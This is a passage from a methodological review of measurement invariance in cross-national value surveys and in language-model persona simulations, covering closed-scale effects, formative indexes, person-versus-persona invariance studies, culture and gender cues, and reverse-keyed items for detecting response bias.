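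Smaller sets of countries were easier to compare. For Denmark and Spain, the researchers let the intercepts of five items differ between the countries: being humble and modest, always behaving properly, wanting everyone to be treated equally, being loyal to friends, and being very successful. The remaining items were enough to compare all seven values. On the six-point scale, Spaniards rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did, and Danes rated hedonism 0.40 points higher than Spaniards did.

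Merging the values made this comparison possible. On its own, tradition would have kept only one unreleased item, too few for partial invariance.

The correlations between the seven values also varied by country, so an evaluator who uses Schwartz's circle to check a model's answers should expect the opposition between values to be stronger under some countries' prompts than others. The study has no baseline for countries such as Thailand and Jordan, which Tao and colleagues included in their prompts.

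### The arithmetic of closed scales

In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) deny that failures like these show a difference in meaning. They argue that a main source of non-invariance is that response scales have a highest and a lowest option. When a group's average is close to one end, its members' answers have less room to vary, which weakens the correlations between items. This can happen even if everyone understands the items the same way.

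In an invented example, three items measure attachment to tradition on a scale from 1 to 10. For items 1 and 2, a person's expected answer equals her latent value. Item 3 is a more extreme statement, so each person's expected answer is three points below her latent value. Chance then moves each answer up or down by one point.

In the first group, equal numbers of people have latent values of 5, 6 and 7. In the second group, the values are 9, 10 and 11. Anyone in the second group who would have answered 11 or 12 has to answer 10 instead.

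| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average latent value | 6 | 10 |
| Average answer to items 1 and 2 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Average answer to item 3 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Variance of item 1 | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between items 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Loading of items 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loading of item 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the second group, people with latent values of 9, 10 and 11 give average answers of 9, 9.5 and 10 to item 1. Each extra unit of the latent value adds only half a point, so the loading is 0.5. Item 3 is far enough from the end of the scale to keep its loading of 1. Metric invariance fails, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that items 1 and 2 mean something different to the second group.

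If all three items had been equally close to the end, all three loadings would have halved, and the metric test would have passed.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answers can handle this problem. Such a model can treat the top option as "10 or more" and so, in principle, recover the loading of 1. But it needs a reasonable number of people to choose other options, because if almost everyone chooses 10, the answers contain too little information about how strongly each person holds the value.

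In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that non-invariance arises from differences in group means on closed scales. They criticize multi-group factor analysis "especially in its mainstream version", so the two sides may disagree more about what a failed test proves than about models for ordered answers.

The arithmetic is sound, but it can't account for all the human results. The end of a scale can shrink a positive loading toward zero without making it negative, and Sokolov found negative loadings with an estimation method designed for ordered answers. (The voice items may be an exception for a different reason, since people rank goals and choosing one leaves less room for another.)

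The five items that Davidov and colleagues released for Denmark and Spain support the same conclusion. Across all 20 countries, answers to the items on loyalty and equal treatment averaged 2.0 and 2.1 on a six-point scale where 1 means "very much like me". The other three averaged between 2.7 and 3.2, closer to the middle, where the ends of the scale should matter less. Closed scales may explain some of these failures, but probably not all five.

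### Reflective and formative measures

Welzel's other defense is to reject the factor model itself. In a reflective measure, the latent value causes the answers, as the factor model assumes. In a formative measure, researchers define the quantity as a combination of the items. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up the units a person drinks across different beverages, and the total is meaningful whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. The items in a formative measure need no shared cause, so weak correlations between them don't count against it.

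Welzel and Inglehart defend their value indexes in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). In Sokolov's summary, they argue that the indexes describe whole societies and were never meant to measure a coherent trait of individuals. They also point out that the indexes' components correlate much more strongly across countries than across individuals. They attribute this to random errors in people's answers, which cancel out in a national average.

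In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, the survey researcher Maksim Rudnev objects that a formative score is hard to interpret, because a score of 0.5 could come from tolerance of homosexuality, support for children's independence, or a moderate level of both. Sokolov doubts that the index is formative. If a future survey dropped one component, researchers could estimate a country's score on that component from the other three, which suggests that the components share a cause.

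Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between individuals. It doesn't remove errors that affect a whole country, such as a bad translation or a national habit of choosing the ends of the scale. Sokolov imagines two countries where people support something equally, at about 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country favor extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages could approach 4 and 3. The countries would then appear to differ by about a third of the scale's range, even though their attitudes are the same.

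Under a formative reading, an evaluator could report that a model's answers to the ten map questions combine to different scores under Swedish and Egyptian prompts, but she could not call the difference a value shift, because doing so would assume a latent value behind the answers.

### Links to outside variables

Welzel and his co-authors think a measure should be judged by whether it correlates with what theory links to it. Their own indexes do well by this standard. Sokolov quotes their estimate that the indexes explain 60% to 80% of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance across about 100 countries. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained to Rudnev that scholars who insist on internal coherence reject measures despite such correlations.

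Kusano and colleagues make a similar case in *The mismeasure of culture* (2025), using an eight-item scale of system justification, the belief that one's society is fair and legitimate, in 30 countries. Where most people rejected that belief, as in Serbia and Lebanon, answers varied little and the factor model fitted poorly. Scalar invariance was acceptable only among the six countries with the most varied answers, including Denmark and the United States. The alignment method classified 52% of the loadings and intercepts as non-invariant, about twice the usual limit.

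Yet the countries' uncorrected scores correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government, more strongly than the aligned scores did. Kusano and colleagues infer that alignment had removed real differences between societies. They also argue that invariance testing grew out of a concern for selecting individuals fairly, for instance for jobs. A selection test should exclude the influence of culture, which is what cross-cultural researchers want to study.

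Critics answer that bias can produce a correlation with an outside variable. Meuleman and colleagues point out that such correlations are informative only if the countries' scores are comparable, which is the assumption in dispute. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that researchers can misuse factor analysis. But they present evidence of bias in expected correlations, drawn from research on intelligence and response styles, from simulations, and from the choice items. For example, if people in poorer countries agreed more readily with any statement, a scale made up of traditional statements would correlate with poverty even if those countries were no more traditional.

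*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the study by Kusano and colleagues, simulates data similar to theirs. Shifts in the items' intercepts or thresholds generally weakened the correlations between countries' scores and outside variables. The shifts inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct, and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction. The uncorrected scores may therefore have had the higher correlation because alignment removed real differences from the corrected ones, or because it removed a bias that happened to correlate with the quality of government.

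In Sokolov's analysis of real data from the choice items, countries' uncorrected scores correlated at −0.50 with people's willingness to fight for their country, and corrected scores at −0.44. Such a bias had therefore made the relationship look somewhat stronger than it was. The effect could be larger for the other components, since choice was the most comparable.

This kind of validation is even weaker for language models, because a model that had memorized published national averages would reproduce their correlations with wealth and democracy regardless of what its answers to the individual items meant.

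### Comparing countries without invariance

Robitzsch and Lüdtke, in a 2023 article that Bratt discusses, go further and deny that valid comparisons require invariance. If the gap between two countries varies from item to item, the average gap over a fixed set of items is still well defined, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. In the earlier three-item example, where one biased item doubled the apparent value shift, a rise of 0.6 in the scale mean correctly describes the answers, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the latent value.

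Robitzsch and Lüdtke also object to the usual corrections because they rest on untestable assumptions about which items are unbiased. With partial invariance, researchers may also release different items for different pairs of countries, so a comparison of Denmark with Spain could rely on different questions than a comparison of Denmark with Belgium. And if an item behaves differently across countries for reasons that are part of the concept being measured, removing it makes the measure worse. They still regard invariance tests as useful for exploring data.

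In a passage that Bratt quotes, Funder and Gardiner (2024) call the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion unhelpful and unscientific, and fear that it disadvantages researchers who collect data in several countries.

Bratt examined how much the corrections matter in practice, using 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. Three items measured trust in other people and three measured trust in political institutions. Across countries, simple averages correlated with aligned scores at 0.98 or higher in every round of the survey. But the averages made the estimates look more precise than they were. They were also less reliable for tracking one country over time. For political trust in Belgium, the correlation was only 0.79.

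These results concern trust, and they might not hold for values. High correlations can also hide large errors for one or two countries, as Bratt acknowledges. Still, even when a scalar test fails, correcting the scores may not change the ranking much, and an evaluator can check by computing the scores with and without the correction.

Bratt also found a case that an invariance test missed. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, when interviewers returned. There was no such fall in the countries that kept their interviewers. The likely reason is that people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer.

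The alignment method found less non-invariance in that round, when it should have found more. For political trust, 18% of the parameters were non-invariant, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after. The change in method had probably lowered the answers to all the items together, which is the kind of bias that invariance tests can't detect. A prompt template that varies with the culture cue could have the same effect on a model's answers and also go undetected.

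### The human results as a baseline for models

An evaluator who finds that a model's answers fail an invariance test should first check whether people's answers to the same items fail it too. Suppose a model is prompted to answer as Danes and then as Spaniards, and the intercept of the modesty item differs between the two prompts. Davidov and colleagues had to drop the equality constraint on that intercept for real Danes and Spaniards, so the model may be portraying both populations accurately. If the difference matches the human data in direction and approximate size, retraining the model to remove it would make the portrayal worse. The evaluator still can't use the item to compare average attachment to tradition, for the model or for people.

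A failure that appears only in the model's answers needs another explanation, such as a stereotype about one country or a difference between the prompts. If people's answers fail the test but the model's pass, the model may be applying one general idea of a traditional person to every country and missing the local differences.

Published results will often not be enough for this comparison. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that psychologists rarely run invariance tests and report them poorly when they do. The published tests may also cover different countries, or merge values that the evaluator wants to keep separate. Instead, she can run the test on the original survey data, with the same items, countries and factor model that she uses for the language model.

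Comparing one persona with one respondent requires more than scalar invariance. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that two people from different groups with the same total score can be expected to have the same latent value only if the groups also have equal latent means and equally reliable scores. Because any single score contains measurement error, the best estimate of a person's latent value lies between her score and her group's average, so people with the same score can have different estimates if their groups' averages differ. Sočan adds that the resulting errors can be fairly small.

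*Don't let MI be misunderstood* recommends that researchers investigate the causes of non-invariance rather than stop the analysis. Suspected causes are easier to test with models, because an evaluator can change one feature of a prompt and collect the answers again. Survey researchers can seldom repeat a national survey with a different translation or interview method.

The closed-scale problem, on the other hand, may be worse for language models, because their answers often vary so little. Suppose 30 Egyptian personas rate the importance of God, and 29 choose 10 while one chooses 9. The variance is about 0.03. If a second item also gets 29 answers of 10 and one of 9, the correlation between the items is 1 if the same persona gave both 9s and −0.03 if two different personas did. The estimated loadings therefore depend on one persona's answer, and a statistical model for ordered answers can't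 make up for the lack of variation. Before interpreting a failed metric test, the evaluator should report how many answers fall on each option under each cue. If most fall on the first or last option, she needs more extreme items or more varied personas before she can test whether the loadings differ.

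## Invariance tests run on language models' answers

No published study appears to have given one language model several cultural identities, asked it a set of value items, and run the configural, metric and scalar tests on the answers in sequence. Other studies have run all or part of the sequence, several to compare people with the personas that a model portrays and some to compare a model's simulated men with its simulated women. The few comparisons between simulated nations or between questionnaire languages do not test the loadings and intercepts of value items. Most of this work uses questionnaires about personality, mood, work or technology, so its results apply to values only by analogy.

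### People compared with personas

Research on simulated personality came first. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues found that the answers of simulated personas did not separate into the five personality factors that researchers find in people. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) used questionnaires on topics such as aggression and mood, and fitted the same factor model separately to data from different language models and prompting styles. Separate fits can show whether one grouping of items suits every data source (configural invariance), but they don't test whether the loadings are equal.

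Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran the whole sequence of invariance tests in four preregistered studies. Each study compared about 300 real people from the United Kingdom with about 300 simulated by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A typical prompt told the model to impersonate a person of a certain age, gender and ethnicity from the United Kingdom and to answer the whole questionnaire in one reply. The researchers used three wordings of the prompt and averaged the three answers to each item.

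Studies 1 and 2 used existing questionnaires that researchers had developed with people. Study 1's measures how much respondents notice climate change in daily life, and Study 2's measures how confident they are with digital technology. For Studies 3 and 4, Cipriani and colleagues wrote new items about AI and chose among them using GPT-4o-mini's answers before they surveyed people. They made this choice with exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groupings of items instead of testing one stated in advance. The table gives CFI, the fit index that Chen's rule mainly relies on, for the comparisons between real and simulated respondents.

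| Study | Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Awareness of climate change, 15 items | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Confidence with technology, 25 items | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.819 |
| 3 | Shame and guilt about using AI, 9 items | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.000 |
| 4 | Anxiety about AI, 13 items | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.390 |

Cipriani and colleagues' table does not support their abstract's claim of "consistent configural and metric invariance". They judged that Study 1 failed at the configural level. In Study 2, CFI fell by 0.016 at the metric step, more than the 0.01 that Chen's rule allows, and they count this as partial support. They count Study 3 as having passed the scalar test, although CFI fell by 0.011. By the limit they adopted, only Study 4 passed all three levels. Every study failed the strict test, so simulated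 answers scatter around the latent value by a different amount than people's do.

Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the two new questionnaires did better because a language model interprets items through a "common semantic denominator" that also suits people. Selection may also explain the result, because the new items were kept for forming clear groups in GPT-4o-mini's answers and so were unlikely to fail on the model's side of the comparison. Researchers wrote and refined the World Values Survey and Schwartz's questionnaires with human respondents, as they did the instruments in Studies 1 and 2. Those two studies, neither of which reached scalar invariance, are therefore the better guide to how value items might behave.

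In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried an invariance test for ordered answers on items from the British part of the European Social Survey. They could not estimate it for any of the nine recent models they used, because every model left out answer options that people chose. On one question about immigration, people used all eleven positions on the scale, while OpenAI's model used only positions 6 through 10. The test has to locate a threshold between each pair of neighboring options, and it can't do so if one of them is never chosen.

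They had slightly more success with a personality inventory. For five of the nine models, they could measure how far the loadings of items on well-being, sensation-seeking and honesty differed from the human loadings, and the errors ranged from 0.28 to 0.46. They got no usable estimate for the other four. One of these was Google's Gemma 4. In 478 of its 512 responses to the honesty item "Tell the truth", it gave no rating and requested a phrase to rate, apparently because it had treated the item as an instruction. This error is easy to detect because the rating is missing, but a model could also misread an item and still return a valid number.

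Chidichimo and colleagues also describe Shen and Han's study of depression and anxiety questionnaires. The simulated answers were highly consistent with one another but fitted the human factor structure poorly and failed scalar invariance.

### Answers that agree too closely

Studies often find that language models' answers are highly consistent but have the wrong structure. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) examined this in 37 language models. The human data came from 263 employees in Lithuania who answered 68 items about their work. Each model answered in Lithuanian as 100 of these employees, using eleven facts about each person, such as age, education and managerial role. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attempted an invariance check based on CFI but left it out of their scores because the factor models did not reliably reach a solution.

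They relied instead on Tucker's φ, which measures the similarity between two sets of loadings:

φ = Σ(x × y) ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is an item's loading in people's answers and y is its loading in the language model's answers. If the two sets of loadings are proportional, φ is 1.

φ can be high even when the loadings match poorly. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 in people's answers and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in a model's. The third item has the highest loading in people's answers and the lowest in the model's, but φ is still 0.98 because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. To find out how much similarity arises by chance, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels in each model's results 500 times and recalculated φ.

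| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | All 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest average similarity, but ten models did no better on it than with shuffled items. One of the ten had a φ of 0.856, which would look fairly good without that comparison. On the two questionnaires about change, only about half of the 37 models beat chance, and a few of the rest had no usable solution. With 100 personas per model, some failures to beat chance may reflect noisy estimates instead of a wrong structure. Still, an evaluator can't treat a high φ as evidence that the items work as they do in people.

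The models' answers also distinguished poorly between different scales. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė divided the average correlation between items from two different scales by the average correlation between items within the same scale. A ratio above 0.85 means the scales are hard to distinguish. The ratio exceeded 0.85 for 33% of the pairs of scales in people's answers and for 67% on average in the models' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model might give favorable answers on every scale for a persona that comes across as hardworking, or might settle on an answer such as 4 and repeat it for similarly worded items.

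The pattern extends to political and social attitudes. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas generated by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, on 52 attitude items. A single dimension explained a substantially larger share of the variation in the personas' answers than in the people's answers.

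If the same thing happens with values, its effect on an invariance test will depend on which groups are compared. Answers that agree too closely with one another have different loadings from people's answers, so a comparison with people is likely to fail at the metric step. But if a model exaggerates the agreement equally under a Swedish and an Egyptian cue, a comparison between the two cues can pass. The evaluator might then report a shift in tradition when the model has moved along one general dimension that also includes security, conformity and religion.

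A good match to the structure of human answers doesn't require a language model. On an overall index of similarity to human answers, the best of the 37 models scored 0.814. A statistical generator scored 0.824 by copying only the answer frequencies and correlations of 163 other employees, with no access to the meaning of any item.

### Prompts that recover Schwartz's circle

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about the structure of values. They gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values with three items each, to six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama and Gemma. Each model answered 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures, with all the items in one conversation.

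Rozen and colleagues then drew a map of the 19 values for each set of answers, placing values close together if their scores rose and fell together. They rotated each map to match a map made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances between corresponding values. A total of zero would mean the maps were identical.

| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Misfit to the human map |
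|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Generated persona | A short biography written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | A value that the respondent holds, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The value anchor had the lowest misfit in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature. It tied with the generated persona once, and the demographic prompt had a lower misfit once, with Gemma 2 27B. With the basic prompt, the answers varied little and were often inconsistent between items for the same value. GPT-4 also ranked following rules first of the 19 values, while people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for close others 18th, while people rank it first.

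When the anchor named one value, most models rated neighboring values on Schwartz's circle almost as highly, and their ratings fell steadily toward the opposite side. Rozen and colleagues infer that the models have an implicit understanding of how values relate. The result supports this, since the prompt mentioned only one value. But the apparent structure also depends heavily on the personas. The 19 anchors spread the respondents evenly around the circle, which makes the circle easy to recover. Personas that differed only in country might vary along one or two directions and produce a very different map from the same model.

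None of the prompts named a country. The surnames came from five ethnic groups, 60 from each, but Rozen and colleagues report a single map for all five. Such a map uses only the correlations between value scores, so even a separate map for each group would not test the intercepts, and could not show whether one group's average score on tradition was comparable with another's.

### Simulated men compared with simulated women

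Comparisons by gender use other questionnaires, but their design is closer to a comparison of culture cues. The same language model produces both sets of answers, and the prompts differ in one demographic detail. Cipriani and colleagues split the simulated respondents in each of their four studies this way and repeated the invariance tests. The CFI values were:

| Study | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
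|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.827 | About 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

The abstract again overstates the results by reporting "full internal measurement invariance across gender", which only Studies 3 and 4 show. In Study 2, CFI fell from 0.953 to 0.932 at the scalar step, about twice the drop the rule allows, yet Cipriani and colleagues count the hypothesis as supported. In Study 1, they call a configural CFI of 0.827 acceptable, after rejecting the same figure as a poor fit when they tested all the simulated respondents together. Study 1 then failed the scalar test by a wide margin.

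A second study, *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to complete a depression questionnaire as people with different demographic profiles. Some items worked differently for simulated men and women. The pattern of bias did not match the one researchers have found in human answers, so an evaluator could not have used research on people to predict which items would be affected.

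On some questionnaires, a single demographic detail changes how a model's answers relate to the latent quantity. A country's name probably carries more associations than a gender does, including its religion, politics and economy. An evaluator has no good reason to assume scalar invariance between countries without testing it.

### One language or culture compared with another

Item bias between languages is well documented for tests with correct answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After correcting for the general difference between the languages, it found that an average of 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items differed in difficulty from their English versions. For the biased items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage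 points. Value items may be less affected, but because they have no correct answers, faulty translations are harder to notice.

For attitude questionnaires, researchers have mostly reported raw differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the models 30 of their profiles in both Lithuanian and English, translating the persona, the items and the answer labels. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages. When they repeated a questionnaire in the same language, the difference was 0.05 points, so chance explains little of the shift. The difference between languages ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok.

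The study has no English-speaking human sample and no invariance test that could separate a change in attitude from item bias or response bias. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) matches Chinese and English answers item by item, but explicitly avoids calling the differences DIF because the analysis does not adjust for a latent trait. This caution is justified, because in the earlier three-item example every item's average rose under the second cue, but only one item was biased.

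One item in *Calibrated to Whom?*, the study of JEV, would be worth testing for invariance. It asks whether employees should never break an organization's rules. In English, Saudi personas agreed more strongly than American ones, but in Arabic the two gave similar answers. The item may work differently in the two languages, or the prompt language may change the attitude that JEV attributes to Saudis and Americans. Answers to one item can't distinguish between these explanations.

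*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) comes closest to an invariance test between simulated cultures, and reports "exceptionally strong" invariance. The benchmark follows 300 simulated employees over six working days. One language model writes a portrait of each employee and an account of each day. Other models read these texts and, answering as that employee, rate four states: engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team, and psychological safety (confidence that colleagues will tolerate interpersonal risks).

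To compare cultures, Vaid and Whillans created new personas for six nations, shifting their traits by amounts informed by Hofstede's scores. They calculated the correlations among the four states in each nation and compared them with those in the original population. The correlations differed by an average of 0.014 to 0.038, depending on the nation.

This comparison is much weaker than an invariance test. Adding a constant to every answer to an item leaves its correlations with other items unchanged, so correlations can't detect a difference in intercepts. In the three-item example, the second cue raised the intercept of item 3 by 0.9 and doubled the apparent value shift, but the correlations between the items would be identical under both cues. Metric invariance can also fail without changing the correlations, as it would if a cue doubled both an item's loading and the size of its errors.

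The average may also hide a larger difference. Four states have six pairwise correlations. If the reported figure is the average over these six, a value of 0.038 could mean that five were unchanged and one moved by 0.23.

The benchmark also does not have several items for each state, so a factor model would have to treat the four ratings as signs of one general condition. Vaid and Whillans rule out such a model because they consider it under-identified, although four items are enough to test a single latent value.

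Much of the stability probably comes from how the personas are built. In the benchmark's usual procedure, an employee's baseline for each state is a weighted sum of personality traits, with weights taken from earlier research on people. Shifting a trait by the same amount for everyone in a nation shifts each state's baseline equally for all of them, so the correlations between baselines don't change. The rating prompt then includes each persona's baseline and typical range. A language model that stayed close to these numbers would produce stable correlations without using any knowledge of how the states relate in different cultures.

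It would also produce national differences in the expected direction. Vaid and Whillans report that up to 75% of the simulated differences matched the direction they derived from Hofstede. But they had also used Hofstede to set the offsets, so the match partly reflects the information they put into the personas. It is weak evidence that a model would portray the same differences if the prompt named only a country.

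### Passing by ignoring the cue

Vaid and Whillans mention that Gemma-3-27B barely distinguished the six nations, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B distinguished them strongly. Their measure can't penalize a model for failing to distinguish nations. If a model gave the same ratings for every nation, the correlations would not differ, and the model would get a perfect result.

A language model's answers can pass the full sequence of invariance tests even if the model ignores the cultural prompt. Suppose the model gives each persona the same answers to every value item whether the prompt calls the persona Swedish or Egyptian. The loadings, intercepts and error variances are then equal, CFI doesn't fall at any step, and the estimated difference in latent means is zero. An evaluator could truthfully report scalar invariance, but readers might take this as evidence that the questionnaire can compare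 the Swedish and Egyptian values the model portrays, even though the model portrayed no difference between them.

A weak reaction to the cue can hide item bias in a similar way. In the three-item example, the averages rose by 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2. A model that reacted one tenth as strongly would show rises of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.12. Item 3 would be just as biased in proportion to the value shift, but its excess rise would be 0.09 points instead of 0.9, and a test with a few hundred personas could easily miss it. Ranking models by invariance results would therefore tend to favor the ones that react least to the cue.

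This may explain some of the results for gender. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the gender in a profile, the models' scores moved by an average of 0.06 human standard deviations, compared with 0.49 when they changed whether the person was a manager. For seven of the 37 models, the effect of gender was smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. These small effects are consistent with the human sample, in which men and women did not differ significantly on any scale. But an invariance test on such answers would have little to detect. If gender also had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions about AI, the excellent results in Studies 3 and 4 of Cipriani and colleagues are weak evidence about the items.

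An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the difference in latent means, with its margin of error, beside the invariance result. If the difference is close to zero, the test has shown only that the answers are stable. That stability is a failure if the model is supposed to portray two populations that really differ, but developers may want it in the model's default values.

### The objection that such tests are irrelevant

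Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that using factor loadings or measurement invariance to judge a language model's capability is "both trivial and irrelevant". They point out that human populations often fail these tests when compared across countries, so they think a simulated population could pass only if it resembled people more closely than human populations resemble each other.

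They also object that a test that every model fails can't show whether models are improving. They accept that factor analysis is not incorrect in itself, but they compare it to a microscope and say the field needs a telescope. Their own method compares how personality changes with age in simulated personas and in people, and they report that the match improves as the personas become more detailed.

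They have a good case when it comes to claims about progress. A developer who wants to know whether longer biographies produce more realistic personas learns little from a series of failed scalar tests. But the developer can still use factor analysis, because the errors in the loadings that Chidichimo and colleagues measured can shrink gradually long before a model passes any invariance test.

Bai and colleagues' claim that only an extremely faithful simulation could pass an invariance test is harder to defend. In their Study 4, Cipriani and colleagues found scalar invariance between people and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, even though the distributions of simulated and human scores clearly differed. Passing can therefore be easier than Bai and colleagues suppose, which is a reason to interpret a pass cautiously.

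Their argument also concerns comparisons between people and models. But a claim that a model expresses more traditional values under an Egyptian cue than under a Swedish one rests on comparing two sets of answers from that same model. The two sets can be invariant with each other even if they don't resemble the answers of real Egyptians and Swedes. If they are not invariant, the difference in average scores mixes a value shift with item bias. This is true however capable the model is and however often people's answers fail the same test.

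*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values that uses Welzel's emancipative values, cites the failures of invariance in human data as evidence that the invariance requirement is disputed. The dispute hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to predict how a country's respondents answered each item, because she can compare the predicted and actual answers directly, without assuming a latent value. She needs invariance once she adds up the item scores and interprets the total as a value.

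Bai and colleagues prefer age curves, which compare average personality scores at different ages. Here too, a rise in conscientiousness between 20 and 60 is a change in the trait only if the items work the same way for younger and older personas.

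## Experiments with reverse-keyed items

If agreement indicates more of the latent value on every item of a scale, a habit of agreeing raises every answer, and an invariance test may not distinguish this from a value shift. Reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the value, can expose the habit. On a scale measuring attachment to tradition, a forward-keyed item might be "People should keep up their family's customs", and a reverse-keyed one "People should feel free to drop their family's customs". A traditional respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who agrees with both is probably showing response bias.

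Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this logic to language models. In the notation of the factor model above, they describe an answer as

x = m + k(w − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the response scale, w is the latent value on the same scale, b is the respondent's response bias, and e is error. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so a higher latent value raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reverse items. A higher bias raises both.

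Over many items the errors roughly cancel. A respondent's average answers to the forward items (F) and to the reverse items (R) are then

F = w + b

R = 2m − w + b

The midpoint is the same for everyone, so it has no effect on how F and R vary together across respondents:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(w + b, −w + b) = −Var(w) + Cov(w, b) − Cov(b, w) + Var(b) = Var(b) − Var(w)

If the correlation r between F and R is negative, respondents differ more in the latent value than in bias, and if it is positive, they differ more in bias. When the latent value and bias are unrelated, bias accounts for (1 + r) ÷ 2 of the variance.

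Subtracting and adding the two averages gives estimates for a single respondent:

estimated latent value = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

estimated bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

### Differences between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Forty-six of the models had open weights, and the other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a separate conversation at temperature 0. The comparison group was 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory.

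| Trait | Correlation of F and R, models | Correlation of F and R, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but without them the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out the items with negations changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so a failure to understand "not" in the reversed items did not cause the positive correlations either.

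These percentages describe differences between models. They would also be high if all 56 models had almost the same personality, because the trait would then vary little. The estimated traits clustered near the midpoint on all five scales. Answers that ignored the content of the items would produce this result, but so would moderate traits.

Some models were biased toward high numbers and others toward low ones. Meyer and colleagues consider this evidence against sycophancy as the cause, since sycophancy should mostly increase agreement. Their method can't detect a bias toward socially desirable answers. A model with that bias would agree with "I make people feel welcome" and disagree with "I insult people", and the formula would count both answers as agreeableness.

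Among the models with released weights, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and the amount of bias was −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than these, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The comparison is rough because there were only ten proprietary models.

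### How the mix of items affects apparent reliability

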